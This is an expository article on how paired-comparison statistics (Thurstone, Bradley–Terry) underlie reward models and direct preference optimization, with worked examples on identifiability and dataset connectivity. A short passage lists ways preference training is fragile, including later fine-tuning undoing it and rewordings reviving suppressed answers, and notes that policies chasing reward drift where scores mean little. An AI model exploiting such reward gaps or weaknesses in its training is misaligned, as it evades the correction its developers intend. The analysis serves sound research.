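# Paired-comparison statistics and the fragility of preference-trained language models

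## From choices between two answers to a trained model

A paired comparison is a judgment that one of two things is better, heavier or sweeter than the other, without a number saying by how much. Psychologists and statisticians have worked since the 1920s on deriving numbers from large collections of such judgments, and their methods are used in taste tests, market research and chess ratings. Developers of language models now use the same methods. A language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text, and its developers then adjust how it answers. As part of this adjustment, people or other models choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developers train the model to favor the kind of answer that won.

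Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups this preference training with two other methods that developers apply after the initial training. These are supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, though one early use was to make models both helpful and harmless. Its core formulas come almost unchanged from the theory of paired comparisons, so that theory can help explain when the resulting behavior is stable.

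### Two kinds of training data

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). These products are very small, so calculations use logarithms and add the tokens' log-probabilities instead. A log-probability of −40, which is a probability of about four in a billion billion, is not unusual for an answer of ordinary length.

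Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with target answers, raising the probability of each target. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The SFT target is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference pair keeps that reply as the preferred answer and adds a rejected one, which tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

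Comparisons are attractive partly because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They add that politeness, tone or harmlessness seldom reduce to a single correct response. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), combined written answers and comparisons in three steps that later became standard: supervised fine-tuning, then training a model to predict human comparisons between outputs, then reinforcement learning with that model's score as the reward.

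### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Thurstone described how choices could be turned into a score. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two weights, or the same two specimens of handwriting, on several occasions will not always give the same verdict. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen produces fluctuates around a most common value, and that the amount of fluctuation can differ between specimens. On each occasion, the observer has one impression of each specimen and picks the specimen with the larger one.

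Inconsistency then becomes a source of information. If two specimens each win half the time, their typical impressions lie at the same point of the scale. If one wins 84 percent of the time, the typical impressions lie one standard deviation apart, with the standard deviation taken over the difference between the two fluctuating impressions. In symbols,

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ the sizes of the fluctuations, r the correlation between them, and x₁₂ the point of the normal curve that corresponds to the observed share of wins. With a separate correlation for every pair there would be more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, makes all fluctuations equal and uncorrelated, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.414·x₁₂ with the common fluctuation as the unit. He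 recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling."

Thurstone called such a scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as whatever spacing makes the impressions normally distributed. He also accepted a group of judges in place of one judge who repeats the comparison, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. A companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, adds that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgments, since there is no outside standard to check the judgments against. Preference pairs for language models also lack such a standard whenever the label records taste, so the label shows only which answer somebody chose.

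*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between pairs of six European universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 were undecided. Fitting Thurstone's model to all fifteen pairs, with undecided votes split evenly, puts London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561 on a scale where Stockholm, the least popular, is zero. The normal curve converts the difference of 0.421 into a probability of 0.66 that a student prefers London to Paris.

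### The Bradley–Terry model

Twenty-five years after Thurstone, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a simpler formula. They gave each item a positive number w, its worth, and made the chance of winning proportional to it:

P(A preferred to B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess tournaments in the 1920s and that others rediscovered it later. In one of its first applications, a judge tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons, and the other two won seven each. The fitted worths are 0.053, 0.474 and 0.474, so the second diet has a probability of 0.474/(0.053 + 0.474), or 0.90, of beating the first. The fit reproduces the totals. For example, the first diet has a 10 percent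 chance in each of its ten comparisons, so it should win one.

For language models it is more convenient to work with s = log w, the latent score. The difference s_A − s_B is the score gap. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by w_A turns it into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ now stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Read in the other direction, the formula is a statement about odds. If p is the probability of preferring A, the odds are p/(1−p), and their logarithm, the log-odds, equals the score gap exactly. For the second and first diets the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds about 2.2.

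Thurstone's noisy impressions can also produce the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that only the shape of the noise has to change. Normally distributed noise, which one would expect if an impression averages many small stimuli, leads to Thurstone's model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that arises when the strongest of many stimuli determines the impression, leads to Bradley–Terry. In practice the two fits are usually very similar, and language-model developers use the logistic version, Bradley–Terry, largely because it is convenient.

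The choice between the two models matters less than the structure they share, which gives each item a single number that must account for every comparison involving that item. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds therefore multiply, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. Bradley reports a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 tastings, in which no taster compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted worths, 0.229 and 0.143, still give the third a 62 percent chance of beating the fourth. A test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model in that experiment, but it does not establish whether one number per item is also enough for answers written by a language model.

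### Fitting a reward model

Bradley's tasters compared a handful of items repeatedly. A language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and most of them will never appear in a comparison. Developers therefore fit a function r(x, y) that computes a latent score from the text of the prompt x and the answer y, rather than estimating a separate score for each answer. The latent score is called the reward, and the function is called the reward model.

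The usual way to build one, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the Bradley–Terry model gives high probability to the choices people made. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one preference pair is

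−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and training lowers its average over all pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the scores been the other way round, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The steepness of the loss also depends on the error: a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the next update, while a pair in the wrong order contributes a great deal.

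The language model converts each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the new layer computes a score as a weighted sum of them. If training changed only those weights, the procedure would be a familiar one in statistics, logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. In practice developers usually train the whole network, so the lists change too. Either way, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for one prompt, so it doesn't determine their absolute level.

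### Expected reward minus a penalty for distance

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step would be to train the language model to produce answers with the highest possible score. The trouble is that the reward model has learned from a limited sample of answers. Far from that sample its scores mean little, and a model in pursuit of high scores may end up exactly there. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the frozen starting model, which is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt the objective to maximize is

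expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model, and β a positive constant, the KL coefficient. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a further reason for the penalty: it preserves some variety, where a bare reward objective would push the model toward one high-scoring answer.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To estimate it, we draw answers from the model in training and, for each one, take the logarithm of its probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of these logarithms estimates the divergence. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and it grows fastest when the model in training often produces answers that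 the reference model would almost never give. For example, if the reference model chooses evenly between two answers and training shifts the split to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

InstructGPT and many later systems optimized this objective with reinforcement learning, usually using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each of many rounds, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers slightly more probable. This works, but it requires running several large models at once and constantly generating new text.

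### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation has four short steps.

Step 1 is the optimal policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that produces the answers.) For any reward function r, the objective above has an exact solution:

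π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model, π_opt, is obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. No model does better, because the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

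Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives the optimal probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Only the best answer becomes more likely. The middle answer falls from 0.30 to 0.29 despite its positive reward, because an answer's probability rises only if its reward exceeds β·log Z, which is 1.03 here.

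Step 2 solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward can thus be written in terms of the model that is optimal for it. For the third answer in the example, log(0.529/0.2) is 0.97, and adding 1.03 recovers the reward of 2. With real language models, the formula can't be used directly to compute the reward, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write.

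Step 3 gets rid of Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt. The term β·log Z(x) is therefore identical in both rewards, and it vanishes in the subtraction:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β · log( π_opt(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π_opt(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

Step 4 puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces the unknown π_opt with the model in training. It helps to have a name for what is left. The log-ratio margin Δ is

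Δ = [ log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − [ log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

In words, Δ is how much further training has moved the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The modeled probability that a judge prefers y⁺ is σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss for the pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

This is the reward-model loss with βΔ in place of the score gap. The language model serves as its own reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is β times the change in its log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Under that condition, every set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can produce corresponds to some language model.

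The proof concerns what the formula can represent, and it leaves two assumptions in place. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single latent score. As Liu and colleagues stress, DPO inherits this assumption from reward modeling. The second, made in Step 1, is that the model is exactly optimal. During training the model is not yet optimal, and the DPO loss has no separate penalty to keep it near the reference model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, which they see as a reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

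### The supervised loss, and one pair by hand

The SFT loss is much shorter. For a target answer y it is

−log π(y|x)

which is the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of minus the log-probability of each token given everything before it. Initial training on raw text uses the same formula. There is no rejected answer in it, no reference model and no β. Lambert describes the contrast as one of level: supervised training updates a model token by token toward a particular text, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

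Suppose a preference pair has the following log-probabilities before and after some DPO training.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −39 | +1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The log-ratio margin is Δ = 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1, the score gap is βΔ = 0.4, the modeled preference is σ(0.4) = 0.599, and the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. Before training, the two models were identical, so Δ was 0, the modeled preference was 0.5, and the loss was 0.693. The supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer would have been 40 at the start and 39 now, regardless of how the rejected answer's probability changed.

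The figure of 0.599 estimates how often a judge would choose the preferred answer, assuming that the changes in log-probability encode the judge's latent scores. It is not the probability that the model will write that answer, which is still only e^−39, or a comparison of the model's probabilities for the two answers. The reference model made the rejected answer about 7.4 times as probable as the preferred one, and the trained model has reversed that ratio. The modeled preference has still moved only from 50 to 60 percent, because β shrinks the margin tenfold before it enters the logistic function.

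The same number determines how strongly the pair affects the next update. Each training step changes the parameters in a direction set by the gradient of the loss. This raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻ with equal weight, β·(1 − σ(βΔ)). For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.050 to 0.040. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting essential. In their experiments, pushing the two log-probabilities apart without it could make the language model degenerate.

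### Four senses of fragility

A preference-trained model is fragile if a small change causes a large change in its behavior, and it can be fragile in four ways. It is fragile to its preference data if adding, removing or reversing a few pairs changes its answers to prompts that those pairs did not cover. It is fragile to its training settings if a modest change in β or in the size or number of training steps noticeably changes the behavior it learns from the same data. It is fragile to later training if a short further round of fine-tuning, perhaps on unrelated material and with no ill intent, undoes the effects of preference training. It is fragile to prompts if a rewording or an unfamiliar context is enough to bring back answers that training had made rare.

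## What comparisons can and cannot determine

More data can't fix every kind of fragility. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Otherwise, several values fit the data equally well, and which one a trained model learns depends on something else, such as the starting model or a penalty that the developers added for convenience. Statisticians and econometricians worked out much of what paired comparisons cannot determine before anyone trained language models on them.

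### The level of the scores

The reward-model loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the fit. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 fit exactly as well as 100, 101 and 102. According to Cattelan, statisticians usually fix the constant by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero, as with Stockholm in the Vienna survey. Zero is arbitrary under either convention, and comparisons can't show whether a judge likes the items, because a judge who likes them all can make the same choices as one who dislikes them all.

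In language-model data, both answers in a preference pair normally belong to the same prompt, so the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives 3 to a recipe and 1 to a summary of a contract, the comparisons behind those scores do not show that the recipe is better work. Nor can they show whether the preferred answer to a dangerous request was acceptable or merely less bad than the other.

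Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does no harm when training against a KL penalty. In the earlier example with three answers, raising the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12 leaves the optimal probabilities at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because the extra 10 cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The constant does matter if developers compare rewards across prompts or discard every answer below a fixed score. One remedy is to ask judges to compare answers to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that the theory does not require both answers to share a prompt, and that comparisons across prompts can improve the reward model.

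### Score gaps and noisy judges

The size of the gaps is uncertain for a different reason. Let T stand for the amount of noise in the judgments, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (s_A − s_B) / T )

The choices depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so a gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives the same probability, 73 percent, as a gap of 10 with noise of 10. A simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has such a noise parameter, T, and doubling it has the same effect as halving every gap. If the simulated judge labels a pair correctly 90 percent of the time at T = 1, it does so only 75 percent of the time at T = 2.

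Econometricians met the same problem in discrete-choice models, which they use to explain choices such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. Each option has a utility with a systematic part and a random part, and multiplying both parts by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual page that draws on Kenneth Train's 2009 textbook on discrete choice, describes the standard solution, which is to fix the variance of the random part. Logit models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry, set it to π²/6, or about 1.6. Because the coefficients are measured relative to the random part, an analyst who set its variance to 1 instead would get coefficients smaller by a factor of about 1.3 from the same choices.

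This normalization is harmless as long as one remembers it. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns that a scale parameter can exist without being identifiable, and that this matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context. Training a language model is such an application. Suppose two groups of judges value the three answers above identically, but the second group is half as noisy. Its estimated rewards are 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. With the same β, this difference in consistency alone raises the optimal probability of the best answer from 0.53 to 0.80, as halving β would.

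The noise may also differ from one answer to the next, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that it is the same everywhere. As Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the model can express disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the score gap. A small gap can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that they differ greatly and people are divided over them. Some researchers return to the general form of Thurstone's model and estimate a typical score r and a spread s for every answer:

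P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues prove that this flexibility brings the scale problem back. Multiplying all the r's and all the s's by the same positive number changes no probability, so the level and the common scale both remain open.

The proposed solution is to have a judge also report whether each answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer passes the low one 84 percent of the time and the high one 50 percent of the time. On the normal curve, this puts the typical score one spread above the low threshold and at the high one. The two pass rates therefore determine both the typical score, which is 2, and the spread, which is also 2. In the experiments on real preference data, the threshold labels came from other reward models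 or from language models acting as judges, so the zero point was only as meaningful as those judges' scores.

Known margins can also determine the noise scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own unknown noise scale and subtracts a known margin from the score gap before dividing by that scale. A single comparison cannot separate the gap from the scale, but several can if they combine so that the unknown gaps cancel and the margins do not. With three answers, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C must equal the gap from A to C. If the margins for the three comparisons do not add up in the same way, the discrepancy is known and determines the scale.

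All these repairs assume that judges weigh the answers and then make random errors. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and models a judge's log-odds as the score gap multiplied by the judge's attention to it, plus a default tendency that does not depend on the scores. Suppose A wins 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. With full attention, this result fits a gap of 2.2 in A's favor and no default, but it fits equally well if B is better by 1 and the default favors A by 3.2. In this model, comparisons therefore cannot identify even which of two answers is better, and neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would help. Assuming no defaults makes the order of compared answers identifiable again, but not the size of the gaps.

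Some procedures discard the size of differences between scores before training begins. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) used DPO to train models on countries' average survey scores for six traits, such as patience and trust. Only the sign of a country's score decided which answer counted as preferred. The United States is at or above zero on all six traits and Mexico is below zero on all six, so their models trained on the same 658 scenarios with every label reversed. Two countries with the same six signs would receive identical labels however far apart their scores were, so any difference between their models would have to come from something other than those scores.

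### Links between answers

Bradley could rank two product versions that no taster had compared with each other because tasters had compared each of them with the other two versions. Whether such indirect rankings are possible depends on the comparison graph, whose nodes are answers and whose links are the pairs that judges compared. If the graph has separate parts, the scores in each part have their own unknown constant, so the comparisons cannot rank answers in different parts against each other.

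Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, C beats D in three out of four, and neither A nor B is ever compared with C or D. The data then put A's score 1.1 above B's and C's score 1.1 above D's, but they don't determine how the two pairs compare. If B is set to 0, placing D at −5 puts C and D below A and B, while placing D at 5 puts them above, and both fit the data equally well. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data can rank items from different parts of a graph if no comparisons connect those parts. Cattelan gives the practical example of two beverage studies, which researchers can combine only if at least one beverage appears in both.

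Software will usually print a ranking even when the comparisons don't connect all the items. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) includes comparisons between questions whose graph has 20 separate parts. The scores for all the questions were fitted at once, with a penalty on large squared scores, which is a common way to keep estimates moderate. Because the comparisons don't determine the relative level of the parts, the penalty alone sets it. It makes the average score in each part zero, whether the questions in that part are excellent or poor. For this reason, the paper used only comparisons within each part to analyze how strong and coherent the preferences were.

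Finite scores require more than a connected graph. The exact condition goes back to a 1957 paper by Lester Ford and is restated in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004). However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if arrows run from winners to losers, every item must be reachable from every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that this condition is necessary and sufficient for unique finite estimates, once a convention has fixed the level of the scores.

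The condition can fail in two ways. When two groups were never compared, as with the four answers above, many estimates tie for the best fit. There is no best-fitting estimate if one group won every comparison against the other. Suppose A beats B three times out of three. A gap of 1 gives this result a probability of 0.39, a gap of 4 gives it 0.95, and a gap of 8 gives it 0.999. A larger gap always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. The same happens in DPO when all the labels on a pair agree.

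A single label can determine whether an estimated gap is finite or infinite. In Bradley's test of roast pork, the first diet has a finite score only because it won once. If the judge had decided that tasting the other way, the estimated gap would have been infinite. Statisticians can get a finite estimate in such cases by adding a penalty, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty they choose.

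Bong and Rinaldo show how to judge in advance whether a design is likely to satisfy Ford's condition. They weight each link by p(1−p), where p is the probability that one of the two items wins. An evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.25 and a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight of about 0.018, so lopsided comparisons add little to the graph's connectivity. Their guarantee holds only if the weakest connection in the weighted graph exceeds a threshold that falls as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is loose, since with 100 items it still allows a failure rate of up to 20 percent.

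Preference datasets for language models contain far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. Sun and colleagues contrast them with public chatbot rankings, in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers have N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N·log N. If every answer were an item with its own score, the graph would violate Ford's condition in both ways, because it would consist of thousands of isolated pairs and each pair would have an undefeated member.

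Reward models work at all because they compute scores from features of the text, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. If judges prefer clearly structured answers on some prompts, the model raises the scores of such answers elsewhere. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions on the true scores, a neural network trained this way predicts preferences ever more accurately as data accumulate. Because the model relates answers that nobody compared through their features, its ranking of those answers depends on how the network represents text as well as on the judges' choices.

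### When one score per answer fits the data

So far the latent scores have been hard to determine, but they have existed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead and ask when a single score per answer can describe them. Their basic object is the conditional preference distribution. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, it is

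ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

where P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a record in the dataset has x as its prompt, y as the preferred answer and y′ as the rejected one. If a dataset contains 30 records in which y beat y′ and 10 with the opposite result, ω is 0.75. The definition involves no latent score, and it leaves ω undefined for pairs that never occur.

Their theorem concerns how the pairs came about. Suppose that for each prompt the preferred answer comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, p₋. Then the Bradley–Terry model fits the conditional preference distribution exactly, with the score

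s(y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

This follows from the odds of y over y′, which are p₊(y)·p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′)·p₋(y), or the ratio p₊/p₋ for y divided by the same ratio for y′. If one answer makes up 50 percent of the winners and 20 percent of the losers, and another has those figures reversed, the first beats the second with odds of 0.25 to 0.04, or 86 percent of the time. The score formula gives the same result because the two scores are 0.92 and −0.92, and σ(1.83) is 0.86.

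Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to hold, but not necessary. Developers often sample two answers from the same language model and ask a judge to choose. The winner and the loser are then dependent, because a very good loser implies an even better winner, yet the Bradley–Terry model still holds if the judge's choices follow it. The other half of the theorem therefore establishes only that, whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits, some dataset with independently drawn winners and losers has the same preference distribution. This need not be the dataset that the developers collected.

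The formula also shows that if a strong model writes all the preferred answers and a weak model writes all the rejected ones, the score measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to produce a given text. The score therefore reflects both quality and any habits of phrasing that distinguish the two models.

Pukdee and colleagues single out edited pairs as a case in which the Bradley–Terry model may fail. If someone produces the preferred answer by revising the rejected one, the two texts are almost copies of each other and so far from independent. The odds may then not multiply as the model requires. Suppose that revisions turn A into B three times as often as the reverse, B into C three times as often, and C into A three times as often, because the editor corrects whatever fault is most obvious in the draft. With one score per answer, the odds around any such loop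 must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to 27, which no set of scores can produce. Training would still return the scores whose predictions come closest to the data. Editing doesn't have to create loops, and Pukdee and colleagues offer it as a warning sign, not a measured effect. They add that independence is difficult to test for long texts.

### Connectivity in four preference datasets

Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits, a reward model has to rank answers unlike those it trained on. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of a connected graph to this situation. Take any two score functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and measure how much their score gaps differ on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio:

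connectivity = min over f, g of [ mean of (gap_f − gap_g)² on training pairs ] / [ mean of (gap_f − gap_g)² on test pairs ]

If connectivity is close to zero, two reward models can give almost identical score gaps for every training pair and still give different gaps for the test pairs. When each answer has its own separate score and the comparison graph is split into disconnected parts, connectivity is exactly zero, because adding the same amount to every score in one part changes no training gap. When scores are weighted sums of features, connectivity depends on the direction in feature space that the training pairs cover worst relative to the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated test gaps is at most proportional to 1/connectivity. An error changes the order of two answers only if it exceeds their true gap, so larger true gaps also make the order less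 sensitive to error.

They first checked this on artificial data, varying how the rejected answers were drawn from 16 items with fixed, known scores. Connectivity was about 4 when the draws were close to uniform. It fell to 0.03 when they came almost entirely from the lowest-scoring items, and to 0.006 when they came from the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another test, choosing the rejected answers to maximize connectivity helped only when the score gaps were already large.

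The experiment on real data used four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP comes from discussions on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model for each dataset on 10,000 of its preference pairs, training only a final scoring layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which another reward model had relabeled.

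| Training data | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy, with larger gaps than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both high connectivity and large gaps. The two safety datasets do not help test this, because PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly smaller gaps, yet its accuracy is no worse.

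Four datasets can't establish that connectivity caused the differences. With two explanatory variables and only four results, many other patterns would have looked consistent with the theory. The datasets differ in subject matter, in the source of their answers and in the reliability of their labels, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt. The score gaps are those that each reward model learned, not the true ones, so they are in units of each dataset's noise and are not strictly comparable. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scores below 0.001 against its own test set. This may be partly because the worst-covered direction among thousands of features is difficult to estimate.

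A more convincing test would draw several training sets from a single source, so that they differed in connectivity but shared annotators and topics. It would also need to measure more than the accuracy of reward models, since the experiment did not train a language model on any of the four sets of scores.

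## What a supervised target fixes and a pairwise loss leaves open

A reward model's scores have no fixed level, which does no harm as long as developers only compare answers to the same prompt. The missing level matters more in DPO because an answer's score is β times the change in its log-probability. Raising or lowering the scores of a whole group of answers therefore moves probability into or out of that group.

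### Free probability mass

Suppose that chains of comparisons link a group of answers to one prompt, and that the data determine every score gap within the group. DPO's formula turns each gap into a ratio of probabilities:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] · exp( (s_A − s_B)/β )

These ratios determine how the answers in the group share their probability, but not how much the group has in total. The group could hold 90 percent of the model's probability or a millionth of it. Answers that nobody compared form groups of one, and their totals are undetermined too. The totals only have to add up to one.

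If comparisons connected every possible answer, all the answers would form a single group whose probabilities sum to one, and the ratios would fix every probability. The derivation of DPO is therefore correct for complete comparisons. Real preference data fall far short of this condition. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, and a typical dataset compares two answers per prompt.

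Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that with two answers, the data supply one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2 percent and the rejected one 1 percent, β is 1, and the labels favor the preferred answer by 10 to 1. The loss is then lowest when the preferred answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 40 and 2 percent meet this condition, and both are higher than the reference model's. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.005 percent also meet it, and both are lower.

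To see where the lost probability can go, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and judges compare only the first two. Training could end in either of two models.

| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.792 |
| Rejected answer | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Answer that nobody compared | 0.200 | 0.899 | 0.200 |
| Log-ratio margin Δ | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
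| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SFT loss on the preferred answer | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

In Model 1, the probability of the preferred answer has fallen from 40 to 10 percent, but the DPO loss is as low as in Model 2 because the probability of the rejected answer has fallen much further. The SFT loss distinguishes the two models, since it rises in Model 1 and falls in Model 2. A separate KL penalty, which DPO lacks, would also distinguish them if it covered all three answers, because the divergence from the reference model is 1.21 for Model 1 and 0.51 for Model 2.

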